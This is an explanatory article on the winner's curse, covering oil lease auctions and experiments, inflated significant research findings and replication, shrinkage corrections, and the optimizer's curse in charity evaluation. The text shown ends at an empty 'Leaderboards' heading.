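# The winner's curse: auctions, inflated findings, the optimizer's curse and the unilateralist's curse

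## Why the highest bidder tends to overpay

The winner's curse is the tendency for something chosen for its high estimate to turn out worse than estimated. In an auction, the winning bidder tends to overpay, or at least to earn less than expected. Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, named the effect in their 1971 paper *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*. Statisticians have since described the same effect in published research findings, decision theorists in the choice among competing plans, and philosophers in cases where people go ahead alone with what they believe is for the common good.

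The engineers came to the idea after their company, then called Atlantic Refining, bid for drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico in the early 1960s. It won nearly everything it bid on, which left it short of money for a couple of years. Capen recalled in *bidding science saved*, a profile in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, that management asked the research department for a way to avoid a repeat. Everyone was cautious at the next sale. The geologists lowered the odds of success, the geophysicists shrank their targets, Campbell took off another 30 percent or so, and the company bought nothing. Other firms had overbid too. According to the 1971 paper, the industry's Gulf leases since 1950 had paid off at less than "the local credit union".

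Each Gulf lease normally goes to the firm that submits the highest sealed bid, and that firm pays what it bid. The amount of oil under a tract does not depend on who drills it, so a lease sale is close to a common-value auction, in which the object is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much. Each firm has only an estimate from its own experts, based on ambiguous seismic surveys. Even if these estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average, chance error makes some too high and others too low. The firm with the highest estimate usually wins, and chance error has probably pushed that estimate up.

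Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988) distinguishes two versions of the result. In the first, the winning bid exceeds the tract's value, so the firm loses money. In the milder version, the tract is worth less than the firm estimated, so the firm is disappointed even if it makes a profit.

### How much to shade a bid

Take a tract worth $50 million, though no bidder knows that, and let each firm's estimate be equally likely to fall anywhere within $12 million of the truth. The estimates then lie between $38 million and $62 million. If n firms make estimates, these cut the $24 million range into n + 1 gaps, which are equally long on average, and the highest estimate sits one gap below the top. Write ε for the largest possible error, here 12. On average the highest estimate exceeds the true value by

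ε − 2ε/(n + 1) = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

With four firms that comes to $7.2 million, and with seven firms to $9 million.

Suppose four firms each bid $5 million below their own estimates to leave room for a profit. The winner's estimate averages $57.2 million, so on average it pays $52.2 million and loses $2.2 million. This loss is Thaler's first version of the winner's curse. If every firm instead bids $10 million below its estimate, the winner pays $47.2 million and makes $2.8 million, less than the $10 million it expected. This shortfall is his second version. If three more firms join and follow the same rule, the profit falls to $1 million, even though the firms are no worse at estimating.

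The remedy is bid shading, which means bidding below one's own estimate to allow for what winning reveals about that estimate. A firm should ask what the tract is worth assuming its own estimate is the highest, because that is usually when it wins and has to pay. Kagel and Levin (2001) worked this out for the same set-up in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*. If a bidder's estimate x is not too near either end of the range of possible values, the bidder should value the object at x − ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). Bidding that much only breaks even on average. To make a profit, the bidder has to lower the bid by about another 2ε/(n + 1).

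In the example with four bidders, a firm subtracts 7.2 from its estimate to allow for overestimation and 4.8 for its profit margin. With seven bidders the cuts are 9 and 3, so the total is still 12. A firm that sees more rivals arrive wants to bid higher because it knows it must accept a thinner margin to have a chance of winning. It is right about the margin, but the allowance for overestimation has grown by just as much. In the exact solution, which has a small extra term, the best bid falls slightly. Capen, Clapp and Campbell joke that a man who wins a tract against two or three others feels fine, but should feel "ill" if he had beaten 50.

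Taking a standard percentage off every estimate does not solve this problem. Kagel pointed out in AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* that if every firm takes off 30 percent, the firm with the highest estimate still wins. The size of the cut has to depend on the number of rivals and the uncertainty of the estimates, which is very high for oil. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million, according to figures Thaler takes from the 1971 paper. Atlantic eventually bid about 30 percent *of* its estimate, varying the figure with the competition and the uncertainty.

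If all bidders correctly lower their bids to allow for the winner's estimate being too high on average, the winner earns the expected profit and there is no winner's curse. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, complains that many theorists still use "winner's curse" to mean the size of the necessary allowance, even when every bidder makes it. Engineers use the term to mean the failure to make that allowance, which is the sense that matters to anyone spending money. Arithmetic determines how large the allowance must be, but whether real bidders make it is a surprisingly contentious empirical question.

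Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2003), in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse*, showed that fear of the curse can keep every firm from bidding on an oil tract that at least one of them would want if it could see all the surveys. Pooling the surveys would solve this problem, and until late 1975 US law let any group of oil firms bid jointly. But firms rarely did so on tracts with fewer than five potential bidders, which tended to be the doubtful ones where shared information would have been most useful. This is partly because a firm with a very promising survey may prefer to bid alone rather than share the tract with partners whose surveys were less promising.

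### In the laboratory

Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran the first experiment in 1983, auctioning jars of coins and paper clips to MBA students at Boston University. Each jar was worth $8, which the students did not know. Although their mean estimate was only $5.13, the mean winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01, so the average winner lost $2.01. The result is not robust. As Kagel notes, a handful of grossly inflated bids heavily influenced it, and the students had no practice and got no feedback between auctions. With repeated auctions, one might expect such bidders either to learn to bid less or to run out of money.

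The same two researchers later devised a problem in which learning should be easy. A buyer must decide what single offer to make for a company whose shares are worth between $0 and $100 to the current owners, with every value equally likely. The owners know the value and will accept any offer that at least matches it. The buyer doesn't know the value, but the shares are worth 50 percent more to the buyer than to the owners.

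Any positive offer loses the buyer money on average, so the best choice is not to bid. If the owners accept an offer of B, the shares are worth at most B to them, and B/2 on average. The shares are worth 50 percent more to the buyer, or 3B/4 on average, which is less than B. An offer of $60, when accepted, buys shares worth $45 on average. Most people instead reason that the shares are worth $50 on average to the owners and therefore $75 to the buyer, so an offer somewhere in between should make money. Thaler reports that more than 90 percent of the subjects bid something and a majority bid between $50 and $75, whether or not real money was at stake.

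In this problem the owners do the selecting, not a rival bidder, because they accept only offers that are good for them. The buyer makes the same mistake of valuing the company at its average across all cases, when the buyer pays only in a worse-than-average set of them.

Sheryl Weiner, Bazerman and John Carroll then had 69 MBA students play 20 rounds of it for money, and told them after each round what the company had been worth and how much they had made or lost. Five learned to bid a dollar or less. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average bid drifted up over the last few rounds.

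John Kagel and Dan Levin tested whether practice helps bidders in experimental auctions. For each auction, they drew a value at random and gave each bidder a private estimate within a known distance ε of it. Bidders started with a balance of around $10 and took part in repeated auctions, seeing all the bids, all the estimates and the true value after each one. Anyone whose balance went negative had to leave. Kagel reports that novices lost an average of $2.57 per auction in the first nine auctions. They would have made an average of $1.90 in a Nash equilibrium, where each bidder's strategy is the best reply to everyone else's. About 40 percent of them went bankrupt before the end.

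*The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1986) reports an experiment with people who had already taken part in at least one session of such auctions. In small groups, mostly of three or four bidders, they made 65.1 percent of the equilibrium profit, by Thaler's account. In groups of six or seven, they lost $0.88 per auction, where equilibrium bidding would have earned them $4.68. Kagel's later survey shows the same pattern, with a loss of $0.54 against a possible gain of $4.82. People bid higher when they had more rivals. They had apparently found by trial and error a level of bidding that worked against three opponents, without understanding why it worked.

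The best evidence that misjudgment caused the losses comes from the same study. Before some auctions, Kagel and Levin announced the lowest of the private estimates. Among rational bidders, this raises the price because they can bid less cautiously. The price did rise in the small groups. In the large groups, the announcement should have raised the seller's revenue by $1.78, but revenue fell by $1.79. That makes sense if the top bidder had been wildly optimistic and the announcement led him to lower his estimate, but it is hard to explain if bidders had allowed for the curse all along.

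Robert Hansen and John Lott offered another explanation in 1991. They argued that reckless bidding might have been rational because subjects could not lose more than their balance, so they kept any gains while someone else bore the worst losses. This explanation seems to fail for three reasons. The incentive is strongest when there are few rivals, but the overbidding was worst when there were many. Kagel and Levin also calculated that nearly all their bidders had enough of their own money at risk to make reckless bidding unprofitable. Finally, Lind and Plott, in *The Winner's Curse*, repeated the experiments with bankruptcy almost eliminated, in one version by giving bidders a steady income from a second auction, and largely confirmed the original results.

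Douglas Dyer, Kagel and Levin tested managers of construction firms in a version where the lowest bid wins, as it does when builders compete for a contract. The experimenters worried that the experts would win a lot of money from them, but the managers did no better than the students. Yet people who bid for a living would go out of business if they made this mistake every time. Drawing on interviews and industry data, Kagel and Levin explain how builders survive in the overview of their book, *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (2001). Builders have learned habits specific to their trade that help them avoid the curse, and the trade has ways to let a contractor escape after bidding too low. Costs also differ from one builder to the next, so the winner may simply be the one with the lowest costs. None of this carried over to the laboratory. Expertise is therefore no proof that a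 bidder understands the curse, and mistakes in the laboratory are weak evidence of losses in the field.

### Did the oil companies really overbid?

In 1983, Walter Mead, Asbjorn Moseidjord and Philip Sorensen examined the results of 1,223 leases sold in the Gulf between 1954 and 1969. According to Thaler's summary, the firms lost an average of $192,128 per lease when future income was discounted at 12.5 percent a year. Of the leases, 62 percent were dry, 16 percent produced too little to be profitable, and 22 percent made a profit. The firms lost money on average even though the price of crude rose from $3 to $35 a barrel between 1970 and 1981, which no bidder could have foreseen.

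How bad that looks depends largely on the accounting. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, studied the Louisiana and Texas leases from the same years. Using a discount rate of 5 percent after inflation and constant real oil prices, they found that the firms had made money. Firms that make money can still be cursed in Thaler's second sense, so the three also asked whether each firm would have done better by scaling all its bids up or down while its rivals' bids stayed the same. By Thaler's summary, 12 of the 18 biggest bidders would have gained from bidding less. The median firm should have bid 68 cents for each dollar it bid, and Texaco should have bid 15 cents.

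A calculation made after the drilling can also make a firm that was merely unlucky look as if it overbid. The three economists concluded only that most firms seemed to know their estimates ran high on the tracts they won, and that some may have underestimated by how much. They also found that in newly opened areas, winners lost money on average on tracts with seven or more bidders. Firms could have lost money this way because they ignored the curse, or because they allowed for it properly but did not know how many rivals they had. Most tracts drew fewer than six bids, so a large number of bidders came as a surprise. The data could not separate the two explanations.

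A later study, *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003), used the firms active near each tract to estimate how many could have bid on it, then compared the bids with what the tracts proved to be worth. It rejected the hypothesis that firms ignored what winning implied about a tract's value. Bidding was consistent with equilibrium where more than six firms might have bid. Firms overbid on the less contested tracts, where they had overestimated the value. In laboratory experiments, overbidding was a problem when there were many bidders, so it is hard to apply those results directly to the Gulf auctions.

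Many economists had never believed that winning bidders tend to overpay. Preston McAfee and John McMillan wrote in 1987 that people who speak of a winner's curse come close to claiming that auctions repeatedly surprise bidders, which would violate basic notions of rationality. Thaler thought this argument was circular because they assumed that bidders are rational, which is the point in dispute. He also noticed that theorists work hard to reach a new insight and then assume that everyone in their model already had it.

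Kagel mentions a more cynical possibility, that an oil company might just be organising a cartel when it announces that it has been overbidding and explains to its competitors why they should all bid less. The history gives this some support. A firm that discovers the curse alone gains little, because it stops winning leases if it lowers its bids. It does much better if its rivals lower theirs too. Atlantic's researchers saw the advantage of telling the world, some of its lawyers and managers balked, and the research vice-president recognised the ploy as "legalized collusion". But the company had been using the method in its own bidding since 1967, four years before the paper came out, which it is unlikely to have done just for show.

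Firms may learn slowly here. Capen observed that results take five to ten years to come in, by which time the managers responsible have changed jobs or been promoted. A geologist at a major company told Kagel that when the bidding department started bidding so far below the estimates that the firm won very little, the geologists raised their estimates, because they love to drill. On balance, the record is consistent with an industry that understood the problem and corrected for most of it, though some firms did not correct enough.

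### Takeovers and ballplayers

Richard Roll applied the idea to corporate takeovers in 1986. Buyers pay well above the market price for the companies they acquire, and the sellers' shareholders profit while the buyers' shareholders gain little or nothing. Roll's hubris hypothesis is that a would-be buyer values many possible targets and bids only when its valuation exceeds the market price. If the market price is about right, those are the cases where the buyer has overvalued the target. Thaler thought the share-price evidence was consistent with the milder version of the curse, but granted that such studies are difficult to evaluate. The economist John Morgan later told AAPG Explorer that the acquirer's share price still falls when it wins a bidding war, and called this "Exhibit A" for the curse.

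In baseball, James Cassing and Richard Douglas concluded in 1980 that teams overpaid for free agents, the players whose contracts have run out and who can sign with anyone. Kagel lists a 1998 study by Blecherman and Camerer among the later work that makes the same claim. Team owners seem to have agreed, and to have responded by colluding rather than by shading their bids. In the winter of 1986–87 no team bid for Jack Morris, perhaps the best pitcher in his league that decade, which Thaler took as reasonably strong evidence of collusion. American football assigns new players through a draft in which the team that lost the most games chooses first, but teams can trade their picks. In *The Loser's Curse* (2013), Cade Massey and Thaler compared what teams gave up for picks with what the players turned out to be worth beyond their pay. They found that teams heavily overvalued the earliest picks,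 so the losing team's compensation was worth less than it seemed. A labour agreement in 2011 sharply cut the pay of the top picks, which made them a better bargain than in most of the years Massey and Thaler studied.

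## Why significant findings overstate real effects

To win a lease, an oil firm has to estimate its value more highly than its rivals do. In most quantitative research, an estimate has to pass a fixed threshold instead, because researchers usually announce an effect only if it is statistically significant, meaning far enough from zero that chance alone would rarely produce it. Reporting or believing only such results is called the significance filter. Estimates that chance has pushed up are more likely to pass, so those that pass are too high on average, even if every researcher is honest and every study is sound.

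Suppose a tutoring scheme really raises test scores by 5 points. A study of it will rarely find exactly 5, because pupils vary and the study covers only some of them. Suppose the standard error, the typical size of this chance error, is also 5 points. The usual test gives each result a p-value, the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero, in either direction, if the scheme did nothing. Results with a p-value below 5 percent count as significant. This requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 9.8 points. The study can therefore find a significant benefit only if its estimate is nearly double the real effect or more.

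Statistical power is the probability that a study of a real effect produces a significant result. This study has a power of about 17 percent, and its significant estimates average about 12.5 points, which is 2.5 times the true effect. This multiple is called the exaggeration ratio. With about eight times as many pupils, the standard error would fall to 1.8 points, and the true effect would be 2.8 standard errors from zero. Power would then be 80 percent, the standard target in public health research, and the significant estimates would average 5.6 points, an exaggeration ratio of 1.12.

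For the general case, write δ for the true effect in standard errors, φ for the height of the standard normal bell curve and Φ for the area under it to the left of a point. Power is roughly Φ(δ − 1.96), and the exaggeration ratio is roughly

1 + φ(1.96 − δ) / [δ Φ(δ − 1.96)].

Both expressions leave out the rare significant estimates with the wrong sign, but the table includes them. *A note on Type S/M errors in hypothesis testing*, by Lu, Qiu and Deng, gives an exact formula for them.

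| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 10% | 3.7 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 52% | 1.4 | under 0.01% |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.12 | about 0.0001% |

As the table shows, significant results from smaller studies exaggerate a given true effect more. A researcher who gets a significant result from a handful of subjects may wrongly infer that the effect must be large to have shown up at all.

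### Judging a study by outside evidence

Using the table requires the true effect, which nobody knows. The study's own estimate is a poor substitute because it has passed the filter and is probably too high, which makes the study look more powerful than it was. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) instead take a plausible effect size from earlier research, combine it with the study's standard error, and work out what would happen if researchers ran the same study many times. Besides power, this gives the Type S (sign) error rate, which is the share of significant estimates that have the wrong sign, and the expected Type M (magnitude) error, which is another name for the exaggeration ratio.

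Their main example is a 2007 paper by Kanazawa, who used a survey of 2,972 Americans to argue that beautiful parents have more daughters. Among first-born children of the most attractive parents, 56 percent were girls, against 48 percent for everyone else. The difference of 8 percentage points had a p-value of 0.015, which implies a standard error of about 3.3 points. But the known influences on the sex of babies are much smaller. Race, birth order and season shift the proportion of girls by 2 points at most, and even famine shifts it by only about 3.

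Gelman and Carlin therefore expected any real difference to be well under 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, the study would have had only a 6 percent chance of a significant result. Such a result would have had a 19 percent chance of pointing the wrong way, and on average would have been 8 times too large. With a true difference of 0.3 points, the chance of pointing the wrong way rises to roughly 40 percent and the average exaggeration to 25 times. If they had instead used the study's own estimate of 8 points as the true difference, they would have calculated about a 68 percent chance of a significant result and an average exaggeration of only 1.2 times.

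These calculations depend on an effect size assumed from outside the study, and a critic who assumes a small enough effect can make almost any study look hopeless. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, calls the Type S error conceptually incoherent and would rather teach people about the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could have been significant, which is 6.5 points in the sex-ratio study. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, which Lakens wrote with colleagues, recommends testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum size instead of whether it differs from zero. Gelman replied that he still recommends using the Type S and Type M measures regularly, although he rarely needs them himself because he rarely selects results by significance.

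Both sides agree that the significance filter inflates estimates. The critical effect size can be calculated without guessing the true effect, but judging how much a result exaggerates requires that guess. In the sex-ratio case, the outside evidence was good enough to make the guess worthwhile.

### Inflation beyond chance

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis argues in *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated* (2008) that most real effects are overstated when researchers first report them. He gives three causes: a significance threshold combined with low statistical power, flexible analysis combined with selective reporting, and interpretation by people with an interest in the result.

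Ioannidis illustrates the effect of the significance threshold with simulated studies of an odds ratio, which compares how common an exposure is among people with and without a disease. A ratio of 1 means no association. When the true ratio was 1.10 and each group had 250 people, the median significant estimate was 1.51. The excess over 1 was about five times too large, so his description of this as a 1.37-fold inflation understates the error. With 1,000 people in each group, the median fell to 1.23. This kind of inflation requires both the threshold and low power, so it would disappear if researchers reported every result or if their studies were large enough to detect the effect nearly every time.

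Flexible analysis adds to the problem because one dataset can yield many estimates. Ioannidis defines the vibration ratio as the largest effect a study can yield under different analytic choices, divided by the smallest. In a simulated study of 250 people with an odds ratio of 2.10, he tried adjusting for irrelevant random variables, excluding up to 10 percent of participants, and reclassifying five ambiguous cases. Adjustment alone gave a vibration ratio of only 1.01, while reclassifying the five cases gave 1.55. Together, the choices produced odds ratios from 1.48 to 2.88, a vibration ratio of 1.95. This flexibility inflates findings because researchers are usually looking for a discovery and tend to report one of the largest estimates, rather than all of them or one picked at random.

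A 2026 study by Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and others provides evidence of this from real data. More than 450 researchers reanalysed the data behind 100 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. The average effect dropped from 0.73 in the original papers to 0.49 in the reanalyses, according to *Same Data, Divergent Results*, a summary by the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026). Since the reanalyses used the same data, the drop must come from how researchers analysed it. Any exaggeration due to lucky samples would affect both sets of results and so would be on top of this drop.

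Researchers with an interest in a finding can mislead readers by how they interpret it, even when the published number is correct. They play down limitations, treat an association as a cause, or present a modest clue about biology as a promised treatment. Ioannidis considers this the hardest kind of inflation to deal with. Interests can also lead researchers to understate an effect. Most meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, put the odds ratio for heart attacks on the diabetes drug rosiglitazone at around 1.43, while one by the drug's manufacturer, Glaxo, found a lower figure that the company did not consider a concern.

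Random errors in measuring an exposure also usually make its effect look smaller than it is. But this dilution lowers statistical power, so the estimates that still reach significance exaggerate the diluted effect more.

### What happens when researchers repeat the study

A new study of the same effect that is reported whatever it finds has not been selected for significance, so if the original exaggerated the effect, the new estimate should be smaller on average. The Open Science Collaboration tested this in 2015 by repeating 100 studies published in three psychology journals in 2008. According to *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026), 97 percent of the originals were significant but only 36 percent of the replications were, and the replication effects were about half as large as the original ones. The replications had less power than the collaboration thought. As *Reproducibility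 and Statistical Methodology* (2026) points out, the power estimates took the published effects at face value, and the collaboration itself acknowledged that those might be too large.

A newer and larger project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), repeated tests of 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. It had much more power, and half of its replications had at least a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect of the published size. Even so, only 49 percent of the papers replicated with a significant result in the same direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

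That is a fall by a factor of 2.5, about what the significance filter alone would produce if the original studies had 17 percent power. The fall doesn't show that their power was that low, because other things shrink effects too. Some of the original findings may have been false positives, with no real effect to exaggerate. The replicators may have made errors, or studied people for whom the effect is smaller. Exact repetition is also often impossible. Tyner and colleagues give the example of an American study from 2009 that used President Obama as a stimulus. Replicators today could use Obama again or the current president, but either way the study would differ from the original.

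There is some evidence on how far low power and the filter can explain the failures. If an original result had a p-value of exactly 0.05 and its estimate were exactly right, a replication of the same size would succeed half the time. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, put the real chance at 10 to 25 percent, depending on the field. The chance is below half because most such estimates are too high. They calculated it from the estimated spread of true effects in each field, and their method predicted the results of earlier replication projects better than prediction markets had. Publication bias does not affect the figure, because journals that select on p-values treat all results with the same p-value alike.

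Low power and selection therefore explain much of why replications fail, but this explanation doesn't distinguish small effects from nonexistent ones. Vu and Faridani estimate that when a result in experimental economics has a p-value of 0.05, there is a 16 percent chance that the true effect is close to zero. A failed replication of the same size raises this chance only to 21 percent, while a successful one lowers it to 2 percent.

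van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, reach a similar view from about 180,000 studies in medicine, economics, psychology and other fields. After adjusting for publication bias, they find that significant results usually have the right sign, even though many would not replicate. They take this as a reason not to dismiss a field for its low replication rate. It is less comforting for anyone who has to decide whether a treatment is worth its cost, since an effect can have the right sign and still be too small to matter.

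An average of published studies is also unreliable if most of them passed the same filter. Kvarven and colleagues compared meta-analyses on 15 topics in psychology with large replications that several laboratories had planned in advance. According to *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026), the meta-analyses gave effects nearly three times as large, and three standard corrections for publication bias barely helped. But Mathur and VanderWeele found that publication bias was generally mild in medicine and psychology, so unpublished studies may not explain the whole gap.

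Ioannidis found a related pattern in medicine when he took the largest meta-analysis from each of 1,011 reviews in the Cochrane Library, a collection of systematic reviews of treatments. Among the 461 significant meta-analyses (an erratum corrected the paper's original figure of 256), effects were smaller where there was more evidence. He acknowledged that this could also happen if doctors run small trials when they expect large effects.

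### Correcting for the filter

Geneticists have dealt with the problem more systematically than most researchers. A genome-wide association study compares people's DNA at hundreds of thousands of points to find variants associated with a disease or trait. If none of 500,000 variants had any effect, a 5 percent threshold would produce about 25,000 false discoveries. Geneticists therefore require far smaller p-values, such as 1 in 10 million, which means an estimate must be at least about 5.3 standard errors from zero.

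A strict threshold keeps out false positives, but it makes studies exaggerate real effects more. If a variant's true effect is 4 standard errors, a study using the ordinary threshold would detect it 98 percent of the time and exaggerate it by about 1 percent on average. With the strict threshold, the study would detect it only 9 percent of the time, and the estimates that pass would average 5.8 standard errors, which is 45 percent too high.

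One correction is to account for the significance threshold when estimating the effect. The ordinary method picks the true effect that makes the observed estimate most likely, and the conditional method does the same calculation given that the estimate passed the threshold. The result is the true effect for which passing estimates would average exactly what the study observed. This lowers an estimate of 5.8 standard errors to about 4 but hardly changes an estimate of 8, because an effect that large would have passed anyway.

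This correction is very unstable near the threshold. An estimate of 5.67 standard errors is corrected to about 3, and changing the estimate by an eighth of a standard error changes the corrected value by a whole one. In *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies*, Xu, Craiu and Sun (2011) proposed an alternative that also allows for the result being pure chance. Their estimates varied less than the conditional ones and did better in studies with low power.

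The more reliable remedy is to measure the effect again in an independent sample of people. Researchers who base the size of that sample on the inflated first estimate will make it too small and may miss a real effect. Ioannidis thinks corrected estimates are more useful for planning these follow-ups than for measuring the effect accurately. He also notes that genome-wide studies typically report all their results in one paper, whereas nutritional epidemiologists often publish each association separately and still use the 5 percent threshold.

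Internet companies face the same problem with A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. If a company launches the versions that test well and uses the same tests to estimate the benefit, it will overestimate it. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction developed at Meta that pulls each estimate towards a prior expectation, by an amount that varies between experiments. On 167 experiments that had been run twice, the correction cut the average error from 1.280 to 1.012 thousandths, or about 21 percent. A version in which the amount did not vary between experiments cut the error by only 12 percent. The correction barely changed the coverage of the 90 percent uncertainty intervals, which was 92 percent before and 91 percent after.

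Mudd and colleagues argue that a well-chosen prior is enough when each experiment tests a different change. If a company keeps testing one change and counts only the tests that succeed, it also has to model how it selected them.

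## Why the best-looking option disappoints

Anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to get less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This version of the winner's curse can occur without rival bidders or a significance threshold. Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Keith Brown had used the same effect in 1974 to explain why companies' revenue estimates for investment projects seem biased. J. Richard Harrison and James March wrote in 1984 about "postdecision surprise", the gap between what a decision maker expects and what happens.

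Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate of their value has a standard error of 1. Any one estimate is as likely to fall below zero as above it, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With ten such options, the highest averages 1.54. Someone who picks the top option and trusts its estimate therefore overestimates its value by that much on average.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that holds whatever the options' true values are. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's error averages zero, because its estimate is unbiased and has no bearing on which option is truly best, so the chosen option's error must average zero or more.

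Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, since even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the chooser finds the best option 73 percent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) attributed this to an error in their simulation. The original figure matches the average gap between the highest estimate and the value of the best option, but the chooser gets the value of the chosen option, which is worse 27 percent of the time. The corrected disappointment also shrinks more slowly as the gaps between options grow. When the true values are 2 apart, it is 0.21, not 0.05 as first reported.

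Errors that all the options share do less harm. If a company compares several ways of developing one oil field, an overestimate of the oil in the ground raises the estimates for all of them and has little effect on which ranks highest.

### Pulling the estimates back

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning a view of what such options are usually worth, formed without looking at the estimate. If true values and errors both follow normal curves, the formula is

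final value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean,

where α = 1 / (1 + (error spread / true spread)²).

Each spread is a standard deviation. When errors are much smaller than the real differences between options, α is close to 1 and the estimate hardly moves. If they are as large as the real differences, α is 0.5 and the estimate moves halfway to the prior mean. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, and Meta's correction for A/B tests works in a similar way.

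An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the chooser knows the estimate and not the true value. The chooser therefore needs the average true value of all the options that might have produced this estimate, which is what the final value gives when the prior is correct. If options with an estimate of 250 are worth 200 on average, they are still worth 200 on average when 250 is the highest estimate in the batch, so a chooser who expects 200 is not disappointed on average. The chosen option may still turn out worse than its final value, but it is just as likely to turn out better.

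If every option has the same prior and the same amount of noise, shrinkage lowers the top estimate without changing the order. Choosing the top option is then still sound, even though the original forecast of its value was too high. Gelman draws this distinction between decision and forecast in *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 blog post. If some estimates are noisier than others, the order can change too, because shrinkage pulls noisier estimates more strongly toward the prior mean.

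*The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, illustrates this with a simulated charity evaluator who compares 30 programmes by lives saved per million dollars. The true effects average zero with a spread of 100, and the errors have a spread of 50, so α is 0.8 and an estimate of 250 lives is corrected to 200. Over ten thousand runs, the estimate for the top-ranked programme was typically about 50 lives too high, although the evaluator still picked the best programme slightly more than half the time.

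In the next simulation, half of the programmes were speculative. They were as good as the others on average, but their errors had a spread of 200. For these α is only 0.2, so a speculative programme that appears to save 600 lives should count as 120, well behind the better-tested one at 200. An evaluator who took the estimates at face value chose a speculative programme 93 percent of the time, and was usually wrong. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives. Shrinking all the estimates did better still, because it occasionally chose a speculative programme whose estimate was high enough to rank first even after shrinking.

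This argument does not count against every speculative cause, because α depends on the ratio of the two spreads. If the true effects of the speculative programmes were also four times as spread out, their α would be 0.8, the same as for the others. Someone who favours the speculative programmes needs a reason to think that their true effects vary that much.

titotal also expected two common features of real charities to weaken the curse, and later simulations bore this out. One is correlated errors, such as a mistaken malaria rate that affects every malaria programme. The other is a long tail of true values, where a few programmes are so far ahead of the rest that ordinary errors cannot hide them. Blanket pessimism turned out to be a clumsy fix. With an error spread of 200, the evaluator had to mark every programme down by about 350 lives to get the winner right on average, when the best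 programme really saved only about 200.

In this model, an evaluator with $100 million to give away should be willing to spend up to $53 million of it on research that cuts the error spread from 200 to 50.

### The charity evaluators' dilemma

GiveWell recommends charities by how much good they do per dollar, and is influential in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Critics have said for years that it is exposed to the curse. GiveWell replied in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023) that it mostly avoids the problem by discounting doubtful figures before they enter its models. It takes trials of seasonal malaria drugs more or less at face value, but counts 74 percent of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements. For the effect of childhood deworming on adult income, it counts only 13 percent, because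 the result comes from a single trial in Kenya and looks implausibly large.

The 13 percent is an informal kind of shrinkage. According to *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, GiveWell's prior was an income gain of about 1 percent, the trial found about 10 percent, and the best guess is 1.4 percent. In the formula, these figures give the trial a weight of only about 0.04. GiveWell is in effect treating the trial's error spread as nearly five times the spread of plausible true effects, which is a very sceptical view of a randomised trial.

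Noah Haber, who won a prize from GiveWell for his criticism, wanted it to rank programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of the plausible range. GiveWell answered that this would discount its estimates twice for the same doubts. That is right in principle. If its estimates already allow for noise, choosing the highest should not lead to disappointment on average. But GiveWell concedes that it can't check whether its discounts are the right size, because it almost never observes the true effects. It also found that it had trusted some data too much. Its estimates of how the value of bed nets differs between countries relied on insecticide resistance data that were probably mostly noise.

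Christian Smith, once the point person for GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, raised a more basic objection in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), published on his website Coverage Critic. The formula needs a prior and an error spread, and nobody has the data to estimate either for many of the causes that effective altruists compare. He thinks it is a mistake to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities, and would rather look at a question through several models.

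Some readers replied that anyone can write down a rough prior, and that the alternatives suffer from a similar curse. For example, a charity chosen because it looks good under the most models will tend to look good under more models than it should. A commenter on the forum version of *How we plan to approach uncertainty in our cost-effectiveness models* argued that the curse is harmless if true cost-effectiveness has a long tail and the errors are small. This may well be true for programmes with many good trials, but Smith was worried about causes where the errors are large.

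He is right that any correction would be rough. But leaving an estimate uncorrected amounts to setting α to 1, which assumes that the estimate has negligible error, and that is the least believable value for a speculative cause.

### Leaderboards

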